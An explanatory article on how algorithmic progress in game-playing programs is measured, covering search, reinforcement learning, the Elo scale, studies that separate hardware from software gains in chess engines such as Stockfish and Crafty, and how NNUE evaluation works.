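# Algorithmic progress in game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

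## How progress in game-playing programs is measured

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker, or actions in a video game. Researchers have built such programs since the early days of computing, partly because a game has fixed rules and a clear result, so anyone can check whether one program plays better than another. The best chess program of the early 1980s played at about the level of a human master, while today's programs play far better than any human.

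Game-playing programs have improved through faster computers, longer training, and better methods, and a match result does not separate their effects. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special-purpose chips and its designers' work on search both contributed to the result. Algorithmic progress is the improvement that comes from better methods, which reduce the compute (the amount of calculation) or the experience a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

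### Search and evaluation

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its own answers, then gives each position at the end of these lines a number called the evaluation. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes the traditional unit as the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. A knight counts for 300 to 350 centipawns and a rook for about 500, with adjustments for things like king safety. The program then works backwards from the evaluations, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, a method called minimax search.

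Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +5 to White. Black will choose the reply that leads to +3, so A is worth +3. After B, the first reply that the program examines leads to a position worth +2. The program can stop there, because Black can already hold White to +2 or less, which makes B worse than A whatever the remaining replies lead to. Skipping those replies is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the result of the search.

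A chess player typically has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves per turn, looking eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) means examining about two trillion positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning cuts this to roughly the square root, about 1.5 million. Each position examined is called a node, and the amount of searching a program does is usually measured in nodes.

Modern engines prune far more. According to its documentation, Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, has a branching factor of about 1.5 at high depths, so each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by only 1.5. At that rate, a 50-ply search takes around 640 million nodes. This pruning sometimes makes Stockfish miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find, so depth alone is a poor measure of strength.

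Monte Carlo tree search, which many Go programs use, spends more trials on moves that have done well so far. If a program tries two moves ten times each, and the lines of play after the first average 0.7 of a win and those after the second 0.3, it will spend most of its next trials on the first move. It will still try the second now and then in case the early results were misleading.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

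People can write an evaluation by hand, or a program can learn one. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make a series of decisions by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent (the program) interacting with an environment (the game). The agent receives an observation and uses a rule called the policy to choose an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The goal is expressed through a reward, a single number the agent receives at each step. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for everything else, so nearly every move earns no immediate reward.

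For that reason agents rarely choose by immediate reward. They estimate a value function, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the reward that an agent can expect to accumulate from a given state onwards. In symbols, the value of state s under policy π is

V_π(s) = the expected sum of R(s_t, a_t) over all later steps t, starting from s,

where R is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t.

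Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a chest that holds 10 points half the time and is otherwise empty. An agent that considers only the next reward goes left and scores 1, although going right has an expected value of 5. The agent can only learn this by going right several times and averaging its scores, and each attempt uses up experience.

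A chess program's evaluation of a position estimates how the game will turn out. Stockfish's developers made this explicit by rescaling its output so that an advantage of 1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning.

In a two-player game the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program that starts with random moves will find that the player facing three stones wins a quarter of the time, because the opponent often takes only one stone when two are left. As the program learns to take both, so does its opponent, and the chance of winning from three stones falls to zero. The program can then learn to leave three stones when it faces four or five. It uses no human games. Chess programmers also use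 "self-play" for test matches between versions of one engine, which involve no learning, and Regan uses the word in that sense.

### The Elo scale

Comparing players requires a scale, and most researchers borrow the one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess organiser, designed for human tournaments. A difference of d rating points predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win:

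expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64 points from 100 games. For a gap of 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. Elo's own table in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) uses the normal distribution instead, which gives 0.64 and 0.92. The two versions differ mainly at large gaps.

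The formula can also be used to calculate the rating gap from a score E, as 400 × log10(E/(1−E)). Draws can make this gap much smaller. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Few people would doubt which player was better, but the score is 58.5%, a gap of only 60 points. The 21 decisive games alone would have given a gap of about 390 points.

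Elo was clear that the rating numbers are arbitrary. He used an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, in which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. A program rated 3600 is therefore not twice as good as a player rated 1800, and adding 500 points to every rating on a list changes none of the predictions.

A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it. If computers play only each other, their games determine the rating differences between them but not how the group compares with humans. To address this, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) arranged several hundred tournament games between computers and people and shifted its whole rating list to match the results. Such games became harder to arrange as the programs got stronger.

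Different conditions of play can produce different pools as well. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated near 3800 on a list for fast games and near 3600 on one for slower games, and concluded that at least one rating must be wrong. John Kominek, an engine tester, replied that both could be right, since the two lists are unconnected pools. Kominek had seen a lack of connections produce misleading ratings in one experiment, where each Stockfish version played only against itself with larger or smaller search budgets once the budget passed about 260,000 nodes per move. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 while the newer versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600, though Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10. The newer versions had become good at securing draws from some of the starting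 positions, even with the smaller budget, which limited how far ahead of them any opponent could be rated.

### Three costs

Strength is only half of the measurement. The other half is what the strength cost, and there are several bills to pay.

Play-time compute is the calculation a program does during a game to choose its moves, measured in nodes, seconds or arithmetic operations. Training compute is the arithmetic done to train the program before it plays, usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single multiplications). Experience is the amount of play the agent learns from. It is counted in games for chess and Go, and in frames (single screen images) for the Atari, a 1970s console whose games are a standard test.

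The amount of experience an agent needs matters less when the experience comes from a cheap simulation than when it comes from a physical robot. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites a system that could produce a billion frames of one simulated world for $25. Experience from a robot arm costs more because the arm can't be sped up like a simulation, and it breaks.

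An invented example shows how the costs trade against each other. Suppose that three methods reach exactly the same score in some video game.

| Method | Experience (frames) | Training compute (FLOP) | Play-time compute (FLOP per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the baseline | 100 million | 1 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^9 |
| B: learns ten times as often from each frame | 20 million | 2 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^9 |
| C: trains half as long as A, then searches 50 positions per move | 50 million | 0.5 × 10^18 | 50 × 10^9 |

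Method B needs a fifth of A's experience but makes ten times as many learning updates per frame, so its training compute doubles. This is a good trade on a robot, where experience is slow to collect, but a poor one in a simulator that takes little compute to run. Method C needs half of A's experience and half its training compute, but it uses more compute for every move it plays. After about ten million moves, its total compute overtakes A's. A claim that a new method is "five times more efficient" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to experience, training compute or compute per move.

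### Fixed performance or fixed resources

A researcher can compare an old method with a new one by giving both the same resources and seeing which performs better. For example, if two engines get the same computer and time limit, the new one might rate 100 Elo points higher. If two Atari agents each train on 200 million frames, the new one might score 3,000 and the old one 2,000. This test suits someone who wants the best player for a given computer.

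Because progress is measured in each game's own units, there is no way to tell whether a gain of 100 Elo points in chess is more progress than a gain of 1,000 points in an Atari game. Dorner points out that how hard it is to raise a score further can vary a lot between games, and that it is unclear whether twice the score means twice the performance in any useful sense.

Even on a shared scale like Elo, gains in different games aren't directly comparable, because 100 points could be most of the remaining room for improvement in one game and a small part of it in another. Regan argues that if today's strong chess engines can draw some fixed share of games against any opponent, chess ratings have a ceiling not far above theirs. If that share were half, no opponent could be rated more than about 190 points higher. Regan suspects that Go has more room for improvement because its games are longer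 and the difference between winning and losing is smaller.

The alternative is to hold performance fixed and compare the resources needed to reach it. Dorner does this for experience, defining sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (steps of experience) that an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score. If the old method took 200 million frames to reach that score and the new one takes 50 million, sample efficiency has risen fourfold. The result is a ratio without units, because the frames cancel and the score is the same for both methods. A fourfold saving means using a quarter of the resources in both chess and Atari, which is why only this approach gives figures that can be compared across games.

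The ratio still depends on the target score. A method may greatly reduce the training needed to reach a mediocre score without reducing the training needed to reach an excellent one. Dorner's doubling times for Atari ranged from 10 to 18 months depending on the score chosen. If the old method never reaches the target score, however long it runs, the ratio can't be calculated.

An Elo gain at fixed resources can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute if someone has measured how much extra compute raises Elo. In 1995, for instance, SSDF put the gain from doubling processor speed at about 70 points. At that rate, a new version that gained 210 points on unchanged hardware improved as much as the old version would have from three doublings, a factor of eight. The conversion holds only for the range of strength and the pool of opponents in which the 70 points were measured.

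### From a ratio to a doubling time

An eightfold gain over three years and an eightfold gain over ten are very different rates of progress. Researchers therefore convert ratios into doubling times. If efficiency rises by a factor r over t years, the number of doublings is log2(r), and

doubling time = t / log2(r).

A sixteenfold gain in efficiency over four years is four doublings, or one every year. A tenfold gain over five years is 3.32 doublings, or one every 18 months.

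Because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the gain, it is fairly insensitive to errors in the gain. If the true gain in the second case was only fivefold, the doubling time becomes 26 months, and if it was twentyfold, 14 months. Over a shorter period, the same factor-of-two error would change the estimate more.

A larger worry is that the formula uses only two points and assumes steady growth between them. A field that made one leap and then stalled for four years gets the same doubling time as one that improved every month. Dorner tries to guard against this by fitting a curve to the best result to date at the time of every publication, including those that set no record, so that a long stall lowers the estimated rate of progress. When the fit used only record-breaking results, some tasks showed short doubling times despite long periods without improvement.

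## Separating hardware gains from software gains in chess ratings

Chess has the longest rating record of any game that computers play, and both hardware and software improved over that period. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put the combined gain at about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. To separate the two, a researcher has to know how many points a fixed program gains from a faster computer, or how many a newer program gains on a fixed computer. Estimates of software's share run from about an eighth to about three-quarters. Some of that spread arises because the studies cover different years, but much of it comes from differences in how they calculate software's share.

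### Subtracting hardware from the rating lists

Grace takes the yearly rise in ratings, subtracts the part that faster hardware would have produced anyway, and credits the rest to software. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling is worth 50 points, hardware accounts for 25 of the 50 points gained each year and software for the other 25. Software's part rises to 35 points if a doubling is worth only 30, and falls to 10 if it is worth 80. Grace found the estimates of a doubling's value very noisy and concluded only that they are consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress.

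Some older estimates are hard to believe. Levy and Newborn, whose 1991 book Grace used, estimated that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper, and that each level adds 200 points. In support, they noted that between 1978 and 1989 the top ratings rose 200 points for each extra level that faster hardware allowed. Grace objected that this leaves roughly no software progress in eleven years. Software has clearly made a difference at other times. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

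AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress on the Swedish rating list (SSDF) from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal improvement. That year SSDF moved to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores (processing units that work in parallel) and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The move raised ratings by 120 points on average. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1. The new program was a real improvement, since ratings also jumped around then on two other lists whose hardware had not changed. Anyone with only the Swedish list could have credited the whole jump to either cause. At 50 points a year, four years of progress is 200 points, so the new computer may account for more than half of the jump.

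Programs that SSDF tested on both an old and a new computer can be used to correct for such changes. One contributor to the forum thread *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!* noticed that Fritz 5.32 rated 57 points lower on a 200 MHz Pentium than on the faster machine that followed it, so he or she added 57 points to the ratings from the Pentium. This correction assumes that every program gains as much from the new machine as Fritz did, but a program that can't use several cores, for example, gains nothing from extra ones.

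Grace applied the same subtraction to Go, where programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. (As a handicap, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board.) In the middle of the range, doubling a program's compute added about 100 Elo points, enough to win roughly 65% of games against the same program with half the compute. The gain shrank with each further doubling. Hardware again accounted for around half of the total improvement, but the evidence is weaker than for chess. There are few records of which computer a Go program ran on, and programmers tended to bring bigger machines to more important competitions. Progress was also uneven. In one series of challenge matches against young human players, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, but did not fall at all during another three-year stretch.

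### Correlating ratings with computing power

The ratings of the best chess programs rose in an almost straight line from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) treats this line as a consequence of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The reasoning is that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with search depth while computing power grows exponentially with time, so strength should rise in a straight line. That may be right, but steady software progress, alone or combined with hardware gains, would also produce a straight line.

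Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used actual figures for computing power instead of dates. They gathered ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted

Elo = 1078 + 242 × log10(computing power),

with computing power in positions examined per second. A tenfold increase therefore goes with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. For Go programs since 1990, with computing power in floating-point operations per second, the figure was 246 points for a tenfold increase.

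Thompson and colleagues also reported R², the share of the variation in ratings that the fitted line accounts for. R² is 1 if every program lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average rating. It was 0.88 for chess and 0.49 for Go. They took the chess figure to mean that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance, and that everything else, including better algorithms, explains 12%.

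When hardware and software improve together, a high R² between ratings and computing power doesn't show that computing power caused most of the gains. Suppose that computing power for a game grows tenfold every five years, each tenfold increase adds 125 rating points, and better software adds another 125 points every five years. A plot of ratings against computing power will then show a rise of 250 points per tenfold increase, twice the true effect. All the programs will lie on the line, so R² will be 1, and computing power will seem to explain the whole gain although it caused only half. Adding programs from more years won't help, because they will lie on the same line.

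The chess figures closely resemble this example. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years. Over seven years, ratings rose by about 265 points. The fitted effect of a tenfold increase in computing power is 242 points, so the regression attributes nearly all of the rise to computing power, however much software contributed. Positions per second isn't a pure measure of hardware either, since faster code raises it on the same computer.

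A standard remedy is to compare changes in ratings with changes in computing power. Thompson and colleagues tried this in an appendix. For Go, the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power fell only a little, to 209 points, with an R² of 0.24. For chess, it fell to 93 points, or 28 per doubling, and R² fell to 0.03. They point out that the test is demanding because it requires faster hardware to help at once, while programmers may take years to make full use of it. The chess data are also too noisy to support much of a conclusion either way, since the typical error of the fit was about 1,770 Elo points, roughly the difference between an average club player and a leading engine of 2011.

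Thompson and colleagues defend their causal claim mainly by arguing that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results, and that owners of these systems would not otherwise have paid so much for it. These are good reasons to think that computing power raises chess strength, which nobody disputes, but they don't show how much of the historical rise it caused. The paper's conclusion also acknowledges that the credit given to computing power includes the algorithm changes needed to harness it, which are a good part of the software gains.

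### What a doubling is worth

A single figure for the rating gained per doubling of compute is doubtful. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) measured how this gain changes for Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Hippke played the program against itself with one side getting half the thinking time, then halved both sides' time and repeated the match, for twelve halvings in all. The ratings start from a published figure of 3302 at about 17.5 million nodes per move, the largest budget.

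The gains from single doublings ranged from 335 points, starting at about 4,000 nodes per move, to 14 points, starting at about 9 million. They don't shrink steadily in between, partly because some matches had only 100 games. Even if four-fifths of those games were draws, chance would typically move the result by about 15 points, so the true value of the 14-point gain could easily be 0 or 40. Adding up the gains over groups of three doublings gives a steadier trend.

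| Nodes per move | Elo at the start | Elo at the end | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 | 2716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 | 3030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 | 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 | 3302 | 21 |

The traditional figure of 70 points is about right in the middle of this range but badly wrong at both ends. One reason is that each doubling adds roughly the same depth, and extra depth matters less when a program already searches deeply. A program that searches four plies ahead will often miss a simple tactic that it would find at six. At 40 plies, searching a little further seldom changes the move, and more games end in draws, which keep rating gaps small.

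Older evidence shows the same decline. In the 1970s Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the regression study) played versions of the program Belle against each other at different search depths. According to Grace, each extra level of depth added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. By 2003, members of a computer-chess forum were deriving 35 points per doubling of speed from SSDF's ratings, rather than 50 or 80 (Nerici 2003, *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*). *The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post from about eighteen years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, estimates about 30, down from 50 ten years earlier. The decline also depends on the engine. In an earlier experiment that Hippke used for comparison, the value of a doubling fell below 70 points only beyond 4 million nodes per move for Houdini 3, against about 1 million for Stockfish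 8.

Nerici also objected that tests of this kind often pit a program against itself. Such matches tend to exaggerate rating gaps, probably because two copies of one program evaluate positions the same way, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a bit more. A small advantage in depth counts for less against an unrelated program, which makes different mistakes. Hippke's ladder consists entirely of self-play matches, so its steps are probably too large, though this alone wouldn't explain why they shrink.

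The exaggeration also affects comparisons between versions. In the Stockfish developers' own tests, Stockfish 13 scored 631 points above Stockfish 3. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where both versions have played many other engines, the gap was 379 points.

### Swapping programs and computers

The most direct experiment is to run an old program and a new program on both an old computer and a new one. Suppose the ratings come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

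| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2500 | 2900 |
| New program | 3000 | 3200 |

Total progress is 700 points, from 2500 to 3200. If we upgrade the computer first, hardware gets 400 points and software gets 300. If we upgrade the program first, software gets 500 and hardware gets 200. The split depends on the order because the stronger program gains less from the faster computer. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced the same problem with image-recognition programs and averaged over all possible orders. In the example, this average, known as the Shapley value, gives hardware 300 points and software 400.

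We can't add the larger figure from each order, because 400 and 500 make 900 points and the total gain was only 700. Buijs caught a mistake of this kind in the forum thread on twenty years of computer chess. Another member had claimed 750 points for software and a further 500 for hardware. Buijs calculated that the program Komodo would then have to rate about 3788 on modern hardware, and found that too high to believe.

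*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) summarises an experiment by Robert Hyatt, the author of the chess program Crafty. Hyatt ran the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same modern computer, and the newer version was 360 points stronger. Further tests suggested that Crafty gained about 80 points each time the computer's speed doubled. Computers had become about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings, or 800 points. By this estimate, hardware accounted for 800 of the 1,160 points gained, a little over two-thirds.

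Hyatt doubted that Crafty had improved by 1,100 points or more, but thought the ratio of hardware to software gains would hold. There is little reason to expect that, because Hyatt measured the 360 points from software directly, while the 800 from hardware depends on the assumption that all ten doublings were worth the same. If the total is too high, the hardware figure is more likely to be wrong, and lowering it would raise software's share.

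Other programmers objected that Crafty wasn't the best program of 2010. Rybka 4 was over 300 points stronger, and counting those points as software progress raises the software gain to about 660 points. Whether that exceeds the gain from hardware's thousandfold speed-up depends on how many points each doubling of speed adds. At 60 points per doubling, a common rule of thumb, software contributed more, since 660 points equals eleven doublings, or a speed-up factor of about 2,000. At Hyatt's 80 points, the same gain equals a factor of only about 300, which is less than the hardware speed-up. Hyatt replied that nobody knew how much of Rybka's lead came from better methods and how much from a flaw in Crafty. That is a reasonable worry about Crafty, but a study of the field's progress should use the field's best programs.

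Adamczewski (2022) compared chess engines at a fixed clock speed and found about the same ratio as Hyatt. Erdil and Besiroglu summarize the result as showing that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in historical chess progress.

Deep Fritz 11 beat Deep Fritz 8 by 31½ to 8½ on equal hardware, a gap of about 230 rating points, according to a member of the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. Such a result refutes the view of some players that all the gains came from hardware. In *Komodo 8*, the journalist Silver (2014) describes overhearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, agree that engines had not improved in ten years except through faster computers.

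Silver ran Komodo 8, a new engine, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a quad-core desktop computer. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 plies on the phone as on the desktop, but it still won the match with four wins and two draws. That score corresponds to a rating gap of 280 points, so eight years of software progress more than made up for a fiftyfold disadvantage in speed.

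Six games are too few to say by how much, but Silver had to enter every move by hand. Readers also questioned whether a program from 2006 could make good use of a 2014 processor. The fiftyfold figure comes from running Komodo on both machines, and Shredder may have gained less from the desktop than Komodo did. Still, the result fits the rating lists reasonably well. Fifty is 5.6 doublings, and adding 40 points for each to the lead implied by the match score puts Komodo about 500 points ahead on equal hardware. CCRL had it 507 points ahead of Shredder 9, a slightly older version.

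### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first played Rebel 6.0, a much older program, against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure the gap in strength, because the Elo formula gives infinity for a score of zero. Hippke then compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and found that the older version needed 32 times as much thinking time to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, the best desktop processor for under $1,000 had become about 8 times faster at running Stockfish.

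Hippke also found that 8 times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That gain is 50% of the 379-point gap on the CCRL list and 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that compute accounts for 30–50% of the progress in computer chess and algorithms for the other 50–70%.

Hippke's division is a mistake, because both gaps appear to come from games on equal hardware. CCRL adjusts its thinking times to one reference processor, and the Stockfish developers test versions against each other under the same conditions. A gap on equal hardware contains no hardware progress, so the 189 points can't be a share of it, and we have to add them to it, as Hyatt did. Dividing Hyatt's numbers as Hippke did, 800 by 360, would mean that hardware explains 222% of Crafty's progress.

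| Gap on equal hardware | Hardware's share as Hippke calculated it | Total progress if we add 189 points | Hardware's share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 points (CCRL) | 50% | 568 points | 33% |
| 631 points (Stockfish's own tests) | 30% | 820 points | 23% |

Hardware may account for even less than a third of the gain. CCRL's reference processor was the Intel i7-4770K, which Hippke also chose as the typical computer of 2013, so the 379 points measure the software gain on the old computer. The hardware gain added to them should be Stockfish 13's gain from the newer computer, but the 189 points are Stockfish 3's. Stronger programs usually gain less from extra speed, so the right number is probably smaller.

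We can also compare the gains without Elo by counting doublings of compute. Better software was equivalent to 32 times more compute, or five doublings, and better hardware provided 8 times more, or three doublings. Software therefore supplied five of the eight doublings, or 62%. I trust this estimate more than the Elo shares because it doesn't require an outside rating list or an assumption about what a point means. But it does depend on the test conditions. Hippke played only games of 30 seconds or less and expected longer ones to give the same result. If extra compute helps less in longer games, as the ladder suggests, the old version might need more than 32 times as much compute to match the new one.

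The factor of 32 also provides a check on the two rating gaps. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, the five doublings it needed to reach equal strength are worth 315 points, which is fairly close to CCRL's gap of 379 but only half the other gap of 631.

Converting Elo into compute by formula requires caution. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, converts Stockfish's rating gains into compute savings with the factor exp(gap/142.987), which makes a doubling of compute worth 99 points. For Stockfish 3 and 13, the formula gives a factor of 14 using the CCRL rating gap and 83 using the gap from the developers' tests, while the measured factor is 32.

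Hardware supplied about two-thirds of the progress in Hyatt's comparison and about a third in Hippke's, partly because hardware progress slowed. Hyatt's thousandfold hardware gain in fifteen years is a doubling every 18 months, while Hippke's eightfold gain in eight years is a doubling every 32 months. *Software vs hardware* (Magnum, 2022) quotes a Stockfish developer's estimate in which software's share is also high. By that estimate, the fastest processors improved about 10 times between 2010 and 2022 and Stockfish's software about 400 times, so software supplied 72% of the total doublings. During that period, in 2020, Stockfish began evaluating positions with a small neural network.

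### Software that needs a bigger computer

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, argued that progress has three sources rather than two: bigger computers, better software, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Modern engines, for instance, keep a very large table of positions they have already examined, which helps only if the computer has enough memory to hold it. Old engines use small tables because the computers they were written for had little memory.

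Christiano proposed two matches to distinguish plain improvement from adaptation. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. If the new software were ten times as efficient at every scale, both matches would give a factor of ten. Christiano expected a larger factor on modern hardware, because that match measures both plain improvement and adaptation.

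In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor of 1994, three years before Deep Blue reached that level with 480 special-purpose chips. After timing the engine more carefully on old machines, Hippke changed the date to 1997. Desktop programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so modern software made up for roughly a decade of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on still slower computers, which can examine too few positions for any algorithm to play well.

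Christiano estimated from Hippke's graphs that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. At the 1995 level of play, hardware progress was therefore much larger than software progress.

The reverse is true at modern strength, because compute has diminishing returns. Suppose an old engine on a modern computer is 300 points weaker than a new one and gains 20 points from each doubling of compute. It would need fifteen doublings, or about 33,000 times the compute, to catch up. If the gain per doubling keeps shrinking, it may need millions of times as much, or never catch up. Christiano thought that old engines basically can't reach modern strength by running on more hardware, and by that measure nearly all of the progress comes from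 software.

The choice of performance target also affects estimates of progress outside chess. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated progress in image recognition by measuring how much compute each new method needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu examined this estimate and found that the rate of progress could vary by a factor of about ten depending on the target, and that harder targets made progress look faster.

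Neither of Christiano's matches is perfectly fair. The one on old hardware can understate software progress, because hardly anyone still tries to write the best possible engine for a 1995 computer. Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, but even in those a modern machine can search a few million nodes per move, and Hippke thought it likely that nobody tunes the engine for fewer. The match on modern hardware can overstate software progress, because the old engine's author never had such a machine to tune for.

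The doubling time depends heavily on the choice of target. Software efficiency doubled every 3.7 years based on the fiftyfold saving between 1995 and the release of Stockfish 8 in 2016, but every 1.6 years based on the 32-fold saving over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Adaptation may not account for the whole difference, because software may well have improved faster in the later period. But someone who wanted only the strength of a 1995 champion, on as small a computer as possible, would have gained much less than a factor of 32 from those eight years.

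## Neural network evaluation in chess engines

In September 2020, Stockfish 12 switched to a small neural network for most of its evaluation. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by comparing the formula's output with the right answers for many examples. Programs that used neural networks already played chess very well, but they needed a powerful graphics processor. Stockfish's network was fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, inside the same alpha-beta search as before.

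### Search with a hand-written evaluation

Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the engine examines the best move first, because it can then reject the other moves quickly. Much of a classical engine is therefore designed to guess which move is best. Stockfish searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and starts each search with the best move from the previous one. It also keeps a table of positions it has examined, so it can reuse a result when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

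Other methods skip or shorten the search of moves that look unpromising. In null-move pruning, the engine supposes that the side to move passes, which the rules of chess forbid. If a shallow search shows that this side would still be doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine stops searching it, because a real move would almost certainly do at least as well as passing. Late move reduction uses a shallower search for moves late in the move order, and repeats the search at full depth only if one of them does unexpectedly well. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, both methods sometimes change the result of the search. For example, null-move pruning fails in endgames where passing would be better than any legal move.

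The engine evaluates the position at the end of each line it searches. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* lists material, a bonus for each piece on each square, mobility, pawn structure, space and king safety among the terms of the engine's old hand-written evaluation. The engine blended two sets of scores, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. Suppose a king in the centre scores −60 centipawns in the middlegame and +20 in the endgame. Halfway between the two, it scores −20. Experts wrote these terms, and the developers tuned the numbers by playing test games.

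### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses no hand-written evaluation and learns from self-play by the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (a prediction of the game's result). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the engine's Monte Carlo tree search uses both. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if the positions that follow it have good predicted results, and the engine plays the most visited move.

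Leela runs its network on each new position it visits, and one recent network uses 7.6 billion floating-point operations per position. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second could evaluate at most about 13,000 positions a second. Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second on the largest machines. Leela can compete only because its network picks out good moves and judges positions much better than an evaluation that takes little computation.

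### How NNUE works

Stockfish uses a type of network called NNUE, which stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda put it into a version of Stockfish in 2019. *Stockfish NNUE*, another page of the Chessprogramming wiki, gives the sizes of the original network.

Each input is 1 if a statement such as "White's king is on e1 and there is a white pawn on e2" is true, and 0 otherwise. Each of the 64 possible king squares has 640 inputs, one for each of the 10 kinds of non-king piece on each of the 64 squares, plus one unused input left over from shogi. That makes 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. The network has two such sets, one for each king.

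The evaluation then takes four steps.

1. Every input has 256 weights. For each king, the program adds up the weights of all the inputs that equal 1, which gives 256 totals.
2. It joins the two lists of totals into one list of 512 numbers, with the side to move first, and limits each number to the range 0 to 127.
3. It multiplies these by a table of 512 × 32 weights to get 32 numbers, and those by a table of 32 × 32 weights to get another 32.
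4. It multiplies the last 32 numbers by 32 weights and adds up the results, which gives the evaluation.

The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, so only 30 of the 41,024 inputs in each set equal 1. Computing the first layer from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions per king, or 15,360 in all. If White then moves the pawn from e2 to e4, one input in each set changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts 256 weights and adds 256 others for each king, or 1,024 operations in all.

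| Change to the position (30 pieces besides the kings) | First-layer operations |
|---|---|
| None: compute everything from scratch | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 |
| An ordinary move | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 |
| A capture | 2 × 3 × 256 = 1,536 |
| A king move without a capture | 1 × 30 × 256 = 7,680 |

A king move takes more computation than other moves because every input in the moving king's set includes that king's square, so the program must recompute the whole set. The other king's set doesn't change, since kings don't count as pieces in it.

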